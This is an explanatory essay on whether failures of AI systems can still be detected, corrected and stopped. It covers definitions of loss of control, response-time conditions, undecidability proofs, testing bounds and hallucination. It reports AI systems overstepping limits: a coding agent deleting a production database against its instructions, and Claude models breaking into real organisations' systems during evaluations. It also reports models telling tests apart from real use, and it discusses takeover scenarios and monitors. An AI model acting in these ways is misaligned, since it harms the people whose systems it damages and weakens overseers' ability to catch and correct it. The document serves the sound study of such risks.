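# Whether the failures of current AI models can still be detected, corrected and stopped

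## What it means for an AI failure to be under control

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility in the early decades of computing, when no machine was close to being capable of it. The question is now practical. AI products state falsehoods, have abilities their makers did not predict, and, when they can act on computers, sometimes break into systems or destroy data. None of this is loss of control by itself. Cars and hospitals also fail, and people mostly notice the failures, correct them and stop them from continuing. Whether the same is true of AI depends on who notices a failure, how soon, and what they can still do about it.

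### Models, agents and monitors

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it by having it guess what comes next in a very large body of writing. When a guess is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between the model's processing units, and over billions of examples the guesses become good. These connection strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. No programmer wrote them, so an engineer cannot trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and a developer that publishes the weights for download (an open-weights release) cannot recall the copies.

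Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This improves their answers to hard problems and gives people something to read when they want to know how the model reached them.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as usually equipped with a memory, a web browser, a computer interface, and code that connects these to the model so that it can work toward a goal with little human help. Agents change the control problem because their wrong commands take effect directly, while a chatbot's wrong statement does harm only once somebody believes it. A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reviews an agent's actions or chain of thought and flags or blocks them.

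### One deleted database, several verdicts

Experts have no agreed definition of loss of control, and the choice of definition largely settles whether it has already happened.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control broadly, as a risk that comes from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, defines it much more narrowly. Its 2025 edition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research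 Priorities* (2026) keeps that phrase. In the report's 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues instead require that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, applied the Code and the 2025 edition of the Safety Report to a real case. A coding agent had wiped a company's entire production database, the live data the business ran on, although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. This counts as loss of control under the Code because the user could not direct the system reliably, but not under the Safety Report, because people regained control easily. It would not count under the Safety Report's 2026 wording either.

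Apollo's own proposal is to grade events. Its researchers went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They then placed those 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three grades came out of this:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which the researchers took from a 2011 US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted for inflation.
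- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, though people can still contain it at a price.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, which in practice means human extinction.

The deleted database would count as a loss of control under the EU's definition but not under the Safety Report's. Apollo would class it as a small deviation, the lowest level on its scale.

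The ladder is useful for sorting news, but it has two weaknesses. First, Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for persistence and severity, so their graph does not really test whether a failure can be high on one and low on the other. Those are the interesting cases, such as a failure that does little economic damage but that nobody can end. Second, their notion of persistence covers interrupting the harm but not repairing it afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, includes repair in its definition, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes. Under this definition, the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes "or revert the system to a previous safe state". Whether the database case meets it therefore depends on whether the company had a usable backup.

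The disagreement causes practical problems. Stix and colleagues worry about people raising false alarms over less serious events. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's 2026 definition because it limits "loss of control" to catastrophic cases, and bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". That makes sense for planning emergencies, but the definition is less help to someone deciding whether to give an agent write access to a database, since nobody can apply it until things have gone very badly wrong.

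### The control loop, and whose control it is

A definition that works in advance has to describe what people need to stay in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. Attaining them takes a loop of three activities, an idea from control engineering. A person or a system senses the state of the world, decides what to do about it, and intervenes, then senses again, partly to see what the intervention did. A thermostat runs this loop, and so does a company with an agent, a monitor and an engineer on call.

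Each part can fail separately. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not classify her as a pedestrian or predict where she was going. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger cold weather posed to its seals, but managers under schedule pressure decided to launch. An intervention can also come too late, as when a patient gets the right antibiotic after the infection has spread.

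Chin and colleagues add a failure in which every part works as designed but the control loop is too slow for its surroundings. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a day can let a room freeze overnight, even with a perfect sensor and a powerful heater. They call this insufficient time variety, after the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a regulator's range of responses must be at least as wide as the range of disturbances it faces. This seems to be the most worrying failure for AI agents, because they can issue commands much faster than a person can read them.

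They also argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver brakes. In the database case, the company that ran the agent lost control of its data for a while, but nothing suggests that the model's developer lost the ability to change or withdraw the model. Whether control was lost therefore depends on who was meant to have it and for what goal. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, for example, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take the developer's perspective throughout and consider control lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. A hospital using that system might lose control much earlier.

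Splitting control among many parties can leave none of them responsible for preventing harm. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of security incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes this responsibility gap, in which a model provider, an evaluator, an infrastructure operator and a human approver each make part of the decision.

### Three tests and a time condition

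Put together, the definitions and the loop suggest three tests to apply to any given failure.

- It is detectable if someone able to act learns of it before its harm is complete.
- It is correctable if people can remove the fault from the system and repair the effects.
- It is stoppable if someone with the authority and the means can halt the running system in time.

A failure can easily meet one of these tests without meeting the others. A hospital can switch off a chatbot in seconds, but that doesn't help a patient if nobody notices that the chatbot got a dose wrong. When a model with open weights is harmful, everyone can see the problem, but no one can halt all the copies.

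Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a related distinction between control, which works before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which mostly finds and remedies them afterwards. They point out that oversight can prevent failures only if it is connected to some form of control. They are also sceptical of the common remedy of putting a human in the loop, because organisations often include a person as a formality, in a process that leaves no room for that person's judgement.

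What joins the three tests is time. Counting from the moment a failure begins,

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the first damage that nobody can undo. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* proposes nearly this comparison. It would set the *shortest* observed time to a harmful effect against the time that alerts and stopping take, under a realistic workload with many agents running at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks the response into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and notes that the steps can overlap: an automatic limit can cut in before anyone understands the problem. The sum on the left is therefore a cautious figure, and good engineering can shrink it.

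Suppose a company has an agent tidy its customer database overnight, and at 02:00 the agent starts deleting records it should keep (all the numbers here are invented). A monitor checks the log every 10 minutes. The engineer on call takes 15 minutes to read the alert and decide what to do, then 5 more to cut off the agent's access. The company keeps a single backup, which the system replaces at 02:45 with a copy of the database as it then stands. The response takes at most 10 + 15 + 5 = 30 minutes, which is within the 45-minute deadline, so the engineer restores the records from the backup before the system replaces it.

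If the company runs twenty agents, alerts queue up and the decision takes 40 minutes. The total is then 55 minutes, so the good backup disappears ten minutes before the agent stops, even though no single component has got worse.

Averages can hide the same problem. If the monitor in the single-agent example stalls one night in twenty, and detection takes 60 minutes on those nights, the average detection time rises only to 12.5 minutes and the average total to 32.5, well within the deadline. But on a night when the monitor stalls, the total is 80 minutes and the records are permanently lost.

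The company could fix this by getting its people to respond faster, but extending the deadline is probably easier. If it keeps thirty days of backups, $T_{\text{harm}}$ for a deletion goes from 45 minutes to about a month. The correctable test therefore affects the inequality, because people have longer to respond when they can undo more of the damage. For other actions, the deadline can't be extended. If the agent emails the customer records to a stranger, the harm is irreversible within about a second, which is too fast for alerts and engineers to prevent. The system has to hold the message before it goes out, which *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* also recommends for consequential actions. So the same agent can pass for deletions and fail for emails, and calling it "controllable" means little without saying for which actions.

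Some of these times can already be measured. *AIR* (2026) presents a system that responds to agents' incidents automatically, and reports how long it takes to confirm an incident, to contain and repair it, and to write a new rule against a repeat. Confirmation took a small fraction of the total running time, while containment and repair typically took about as long as the task itself. These results are encouraging, but they have a major limitation, because confirmation time is measured only from when one of the system's rules fires. The time taken to detect failures that no rule describes is therefore not measured, and such failures are likely to dominate $T_{\text{detect}}$ in practice.

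Meeting the time condition contains an incident but does not correct the fault that caused it. If the engineer cuts off the agent at 02:30 and the company restarts it the next evening, the model still has the same fault.

### Five break conditions

A break in governance is a serious failure that no responsible party can detect, correct or stop, with no clear way to regain that ability. Five conditions would be signs of such a break.

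| Break condition | When it holds | Test it would defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | No general method can settle in advance, for every system and every input, whether the system will do something prohibited | Detectable, so far as detection relies on proof before release |
| Undetectable errors | Silent errors (wrong outputs or actions that raise no warning) take full effect before anyone able to act could learn of them | Detectable |
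| No rollback | People can return neither to an earlier version of the model nor to an earlier state of the affected systems | Correctable |
| Autonomous spread | The system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help, faster than people can remove them | Stoppable |
| Lost external control | Nobody outside the developer can find out what the system is doing or make it halt | Detectable and stoppable, for everyone except the developer |

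No regulator or standards body has adopted this list or the three tests. They are one possible way to arrange existing criteria: directing, modifying and shutting down, from the Code; returning to a safe state, from the Institute for Security and Technology; and the risk of systems evading oversight or replicating, from the Safety Report.

One condition alone does not constitute a break. A company with no backups meets the no-rollback condition for its own database, but it can still see what its agent does and switch it off. The conditions become dangerous in combination, and four of them directly affect the inequality. Undetectable errors push $T_{\text{detect}}$ past the deadline, and autonomous spread does the same to $T_{\text{stop}}$. Lost external control leaves outsiders no point at which they could decide anything, and the absence of rollback makes $T_{\text{harm}}$ earlier. Undecidability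 does not directly affect the inequality, because it limits what anyone can prove about a system before running it, while every term in the inequality is a time measured on a running system.

### "Not yet", and "already"

The best-argued case that AI systems are not yet beyond control came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, in mid-2024. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, took from earlier theory a list of seven characteristics that an AI system might need to take over the world with catastrophic results. Six are capabilities: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing new technology and being economically productive. The seventh is having dangerous goals. The risk is then

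$$R = P_T(C_1,\dots,C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

or the chance that a system could take over, times the chance that it would then do so and cause a catastrophe.

Baum compared this list with the models of the day and found that they fell "well short". The largest gap was in strategizing. For example, when researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for sentences that still make sense with their words reversed, it offered "Survive to both need we". Baum found that models were useful hacking tools for people, but saw no sign that they could run operations by themselves at the level a takeover might need. Baum considered the probability that current models could take over low, "perhaps very low", but above zero, because models might have undiscovered abilities, theorists might be wrong about what a takeover requires, and a model might be hiding what it can do. Baum advised monitoring the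 seven characteristics for change, preparing stronger measures, and holding off on drastic ones until warning signs appeared.

Baum's findings are now more dated than the method. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for loss of control in the strong sense they use, and could not combine those capabilities over long periods in the real world. But they also reported that the length of task agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months. By the end of 2026, the strongest models were often finishing software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in August, lists agents with high levels of cyber autonomy among the new developments and singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos for continuous monitoring. At least two of the gaps Baum identified, strategizing and autonomous hacking,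 have therefore narrowed a great deal, which by Baum's rule is a reason to do more than monitor.

Uuk and colleagues gave a more recent answer of "not yet" in October 2026. They rated 19 experimental studies on how well each measured what it set out to measure, and concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

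Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in degrees, and they reject the idea of a threshold that AI has yet to cross. They say people already lose some control to systems far below superintelligence. For example, Air Canada's chatbot offered discounts against company policy, and an AI system in the Netherlands wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. *Signals in the Noise* likewise describes a loss of control that can build up through drift and dependency, without a single dramatic event.

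Part of this follows from the definition. If control is the ability to set and reach goals, then a deadlocked parliament and a drunk driver have also lost some, and it would be surprising if AI had never reduced anyone's control. Baum could accept all of Chin and colleagues' examples without changing any numerical estimates. The disagreement is over whether small losses stay separate, each an accident that somebody corrects, or weaken people's ability to catch the next one. There is some evidence that they weaken it. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI, and an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If people do the sensing, both effects lengthen $T_{\text{detect}}$. Neither study comes close to showing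 that the losses add up across a whole society.

Watching for warning signs must also meet the time condition, because it works only if the signs appear, governments decide and their measures take effect before the damage is irreversible. Baum concedes that measures taken after a takeover might be impossible. Detection seems to be the weakest part of this process. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may have no responsible way to run a realistic test for the most dangerous properties.

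## What undecidability proves about controlling AI

Undecidability is the only one of the five break conditions that mathematicians have proved to hold. The proof applies equally to spreadsheets and phone apps, so whether it shows that people cannot control advanced AI, as several writers conclude, depends on exactly what it rules out.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that prints "hello" again and again. Often nobody can tell which a program will do by reading its code. For example, a program might go through the even numbers above 2 and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false, so predicting whether it stops means settling the conjecture.

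The halting problem is to find a single method that can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether a given program will finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. If someone had written one, called Halts, anyone could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program, uses Halts to find out whether that program finishes when its input is its own text, and does the opposite. If Halts reports "finishes", Contrary loops forever, and if Halts reports "runs forever", Contrary stops at once. When Contrary is given its own text, whatever Halts reports about it is wrong, so Halts can't be correct for all programs.

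A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single method can finish with the right answer for every instance of it. The term applies to the whole set of instances, not to any one of them. A different method might handle Contrary correctly, but it would fail on its own version of Contrary.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost anything a person might want to know about a program's behaviour. Under Rice's theorem, no general method can decide which programs have a given property if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. It is therefore undecidable whether a program ever prints the letter X or ever does something prohibited. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text alone, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which is decidable.

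### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds. They imagine a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and any data, always finishes, and returns "true" exactly when running the program on that data would harm people. A control program could then block every harmful run and allow all the others. The argument that no such checker exists has five steps:

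1. Take any program T and any input I, and seal T off from the outside world, so that running it cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has finished, carries out some harmful action.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
4. The harm-checker, applied to HaltHarm, therefore returns "true" exactly when T finishes on I.
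5. Since T and I could be anything, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Every step of the proof is valid, but none depends on intelligence. The same steps prove that no program can perfectly check whether other programs will print the letter X. The argument involves superintelligence only by further assuming that such a machine could simulate any program on any input and take at least one harmful action. An ordinary laptop with an internet connection comes close to meeting that assumption.

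The result also depends heavily on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. The control program must block harmful runs and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, a switch that blocks everything would meet the definition. Their practical conclusion is also much milder than their title suggests. They accept that, in the best case, people would have to tolerate an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

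### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on control theory, philosophy, economics and other fields to argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy holds that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's survival is at stake, so anything short of certainty counts as failure.

In the core of the argument, Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them.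 Yampolskiy tries to prove that none of the four can guarantee both safety and control.

For explicit control, the proof is a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" breaks it whether it obeys or disobeys. The argument is valid but establishes very little, because no human or machine can carry out every order that somebody can phrase. A car that reports a contradictory order and carries on as before is still under control. Yampolskiy took inspiration from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which also rests on self-reference, but does not derive the paradox from it.

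Yampolskiy offers arguments rather than proofs against the other three types of control. He predicts that under delegated control, an AI acting on the wishes of a wiser future humanity would end up replacing or remaking the people alive now. This is a philosophical claim about identity and values, though it may be right. He places implicit and aligned control at intermediate points on a curve where more autonomy means less safety, but no measurements support the curve.

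Yampolskiy also borrows impossibility theorems from other fields. The proofs are valid, but applying each one to AI control takes an extra step, usually an analogy. One theorem concerns programs that classify people, for example as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. Unless the program makes no errors or every group repays at the same rate, it cannot have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups and also make positive predictions that are correct equally often in each group. Designers therefore have to choose which kind of fairness to give up, but the theorem does not show that they cannot correct the program or switch it off.

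Rice's theorem is the most relevant of these results, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, raises a serious objection to applying it to AI. He points out that developers design their own systems, so they don't have to deal with an arbitrary one. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts it holds in practice, because few researchers work on safety. He puts the share at about 1%, since about 10,000 people attend a top machine-learning conference and perhaps 100 go to its safety workshop. Even if each safety researcher were ten times as productive as the others, by his estimate they would have only a 9% chance of building the first general AI, leaving a 91% chance that it would be an arbitrary one.

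The headcount argument relies on a guess about who will win the race, and it looks weak now that a few companies with their own safety teams build the strongest models. A better argument for the same conclusion is that training sets a language model's weights, so even a very safety-minded company has not designed its model in detail. Russell's reply works for systems that people design so that they can prove things about them, but current language models are not designed that way.

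### What the theorems leave open

Even when no general method can check every program, people may still be able to check a particular one. Yampolskiy gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify completely from its code. A harder example is the busy beaver problem, which is to find which of the very simple machines with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method solves this for every number of states. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported exact answers only for machines with fewer than five states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that any five-state machine that stops does so within 47,176,870 steps. People can settle individual cases, but the theorem guarantees that they will keep needing new ideas.

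Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this reply has a limit. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of proof rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and the statement that a particular AI system is safe could be one of them. But nobody has shown this for any real model, and engineers are likely to run out of computing time long before they reach this limit.

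#### Finite machines

Real computers are finite, which makes questions about them decidable in principle. A machine with $M$ bits of memory has only $2^M$ possible states. If it takes no further input, a checker can run it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. Similarly, a checker could try all $2^L$ possible inputs to a neural network that takes $L$ bits. But there are $2^{1000}$, or roughly $10^{301}$, possible prompts of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters), which is far too many to check in practice.

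Gumbau Mezquita adds that, in the worst case, every known method of checking even one fixed finite system requires an exponentially growing search. Whether a guarantee holds for every possible finite configuration is also undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Most companies don't need such a broad guarantee because they run a particular system on particular hardware. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI would need one because it could rewrite itself into a new configuration, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

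That conclusion is too strong. The theorem rules out a general method for judging arbitrary self-modifications, but we can still prove things about particular programs. For example, suppose a program learns one more digit of pi every night and, when asked, prints all the digits it knows. What it computes changes every night, yet a short proof shows that every future version will print only digits. The theorem also allows systems that accept a modification only if it comes with a proof, although nobody knows how to build a capable AI that way.

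#### Checkers that refuse when in doubt

A checker can also reject whatever it cannot verify. The harm theorem does not apply to such a checker, because the checker no longer has to allow every harmless run. Gumbau Mezquita describes the trade-off as a trilemma in which no checker can approve only safe systems, approve every safe system, and do so quickly. Engineers who prove software correct for uses such as train scheduling give up on approving every safe system and accept only restricted programs. Alfonseca and colleagues object that a superintelligence restricted in this way would be no help with epidemics or climate change. Their objection is about usefulness, and people might reasonably accept a less useful system.

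*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs no advance proof about the model. A second program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any that fails its check with a harmless default. Every output of the combined system therefore passes the check by construction, whatever the model has learned. The judge has to determine only whether the current output is prohibited, not whether the system will ever do something prohibited.

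That question is much easier for some outputs. A judge can reliably recognise a database command that deletes records. But deciding whether a 5,000-line program will ever do harm is the original problem again, and a cautious judge would have to reject a lot of good code. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

#### Systems that must stop

Melo and colleagues mainly propose building AI systems that are certain to halt. A single pass through a standard neural network always halts, because it takes a fixed number of operations. A chatbot repeats such passes until the model produces an end marker, and developers cap the number of repeats in case it never does. An agent adds an outer loop around the chatbot, which may have no cap. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps,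 or a penalty that adds up until it outweighs any reward for continuing. The counter seems better because it works whatever the model has learned, while the penalty works only if the system actually maximises the formula its designers wrote down.

A cap on the number of steps defeats the harm argument. If T can run for at most a million steps, the checker can run T in isolation for that long and see whether it finishes. This takes about as much computation as the run itself, and the checker must know the input in advance, which it doesn't for an agent on the open internet. Melo and colleagues are also clear that halting only makes alignment decidable. Checking may still be impractical, and the system may still be misaligned. For example, an agent can wipe a company's database well within any reasonable step limit.

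### Ordinary software has the same problem

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper that starts from Gödel and Turing, concludes that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. The same is true of a spreadsheet with macros. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps anyway and are generally right to do so. If undecidability were enough to cause a break in governance, that break would have come with the first general-purpose computers.

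People keep ordinary software safe in practice by limiting what it can access, testing it, reading its code and fixing it when it goes wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that these methods would work on a superintelligence, partly because learning systems adapt in ways that are hard to foresee. They may well be right, but they concede that computability theory cannot answer the question, so answering it requires evidence about particular systems.

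### The theorem that hallucination is inevitable

A related proof concerns hallucination, in which a language model states something false as if it were true. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published it in 2024 under the title *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It uses the same sort of construction as Turing's. Put the models in a numbered list that a computer can generate, and number all possible questions too. Then define the "true" answer to question $i$ as something different from what each of models 1 to $i$ would answer:

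$$f(s_i) \neq h_j(s_i) \quad \text{for every } j \le i$$

Here $s_i$ is question $i$, $h_j$ is model $j$ and $f$ is the truth. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it. Every model on the list is wrong infinitely often, and more training data cannot prevent this, because the retrained model is also on the list.

The proof assumes that a hallucination is any departure from the true function $f$, that every question has an answer the model must match, and that $f$ can be any computable function, including one built from the models' own mistakes. In real subjects such as addition, the truth is fixed independently of the models, and a short program with enough memory gets every sum right. The assumption that a model must always answer matters even more. A system that answers only from a checked list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never state a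 falsehood, but it would still hallucinate by the theorem's definition.

The theorem rules out a model that is right about everything in every conceivable world. It does not show how often models err in medicine or law, or whether anyone would notice the errors. The hallucinations people encounter have more ordinary causes in how developers train and score models.

### What testing gives instead of proof

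Without a proof, people can run the system many times and count failures. Suppose it fails on a fraction $p$ of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

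After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After a million such runs, the bound is 3 in a million, which would still allow up to 300 failures a day in a product that handles 100 million requests a day. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators require it.

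Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would have a 96% chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 runs, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

These numbers are only an illustration, because the six runs were not independent. Four were repeats of one exercise, and all four attacked the same company, which had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. All six took place in one outside partner's test environments, where a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. Because they shared this cause, they are much weaker evidence about a rate than six separate accidents would be. The count was also incomplete, since Anthropic later found a seventh run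 in transcripts that its first search had missed.

The more serious problem is that a failure rate applies only to the mix of tests that produced it. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents as a new test, Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, two runs give a 96% chance of seeing the failure. Before the incidents, the company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It built the new test once it knew what to look for, and it remains unsure how well the test reflects real behaviour. Still, the contrast between two runs and 70,000 suggests that choosing the right situations matters far more than adding runs.

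When a medical trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. AI testers also have to ask whether the model behaves the same way when it can detect that it is being tested. If it doesn't, the 3/n bound applies only to its behavior in tests.

### A criterion people can use

Undecidability in the strict sense applies to every general-purpose computer, so it can't by itself show that control of AI has broken down. A workable, narrower sign would be a consequential safety question that no available proof, test or conservative restriction can settle before the damage is irreversible.

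The company can stop the agent that tidies its customer database overnight from deleting records it should keep by withholding permission to delete, though this also makes the agent less useful. If the agent garbles no addresses in about 30,000 trials on representative, independently chosen records, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that it garbles no more than one address in 10,000.

Suppose the agent has also written code for the payment system, and someone asks whether it contains a flaw that will appear only next year. A proof is probably unavailable, and tests could easily miss the flaw. The company can still decline to run the code, so the question does not yet meet the criterion. It would if the payment system already depended on the code, nobody could take the code out of service, and the damage would come before anyone could finish examining it.

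Not running a system is nearly always an option at the start, but much less so once other people depend on it or have copies of its weights.

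## Wrong answers that give no warning

Once people depend on a language model, switching it off is disruptive, so keeping it under control mostly means noticing its mistakes in time. Hallucinations are hard to notice because a model's false statements are usually as fluent and specific as its true ones. Many give no warning before they take effect.

### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weights model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace errors like this to two causes, one in each stage of training.

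The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model that imitates the statistics of a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones that were in the text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample has left out: the share of the sample that consists of things appearing exactly once is roughly the chance that the next thing will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. The base model has learned that a date belongs in that position, so it produces a date, which is nearly always wrong. Leaving out two terms that become negligible with enough data and enough possible wrong answers, the result is

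$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \delta$$

where err is the model's error rate, sr is the share of training facts that appear once, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, so the base model in this example should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

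*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this bound, without questions or the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add both, and derive the bound from a more general one. Any language model can double as a checker of statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would give them low probabilities, and would therefore be a good checker. It follows that a model that checks badly must also write badly:

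$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{check}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{check}}$ is the share of statements the checker misjudges when half are true and half are random errors, and $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones. For a birthday that was not in the training text, the checker does no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{check}}$ is about one half and the error rate is close to 1.

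This version also covers mistakes unrelated to rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text in chunks called tokens (in this case D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. The bound allows a model that always replies "I don't know", because such a model imitates its training text very poorly and has a large $\delta$.

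The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit at best. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also discourage models from admitting ignorance, because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and developers train models on those preferences.

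The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

With $t$ at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline.

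OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same research, shows that a model can score slightly higher on accuracy than another while giving far more wrong answers. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%.

### How often current models do it

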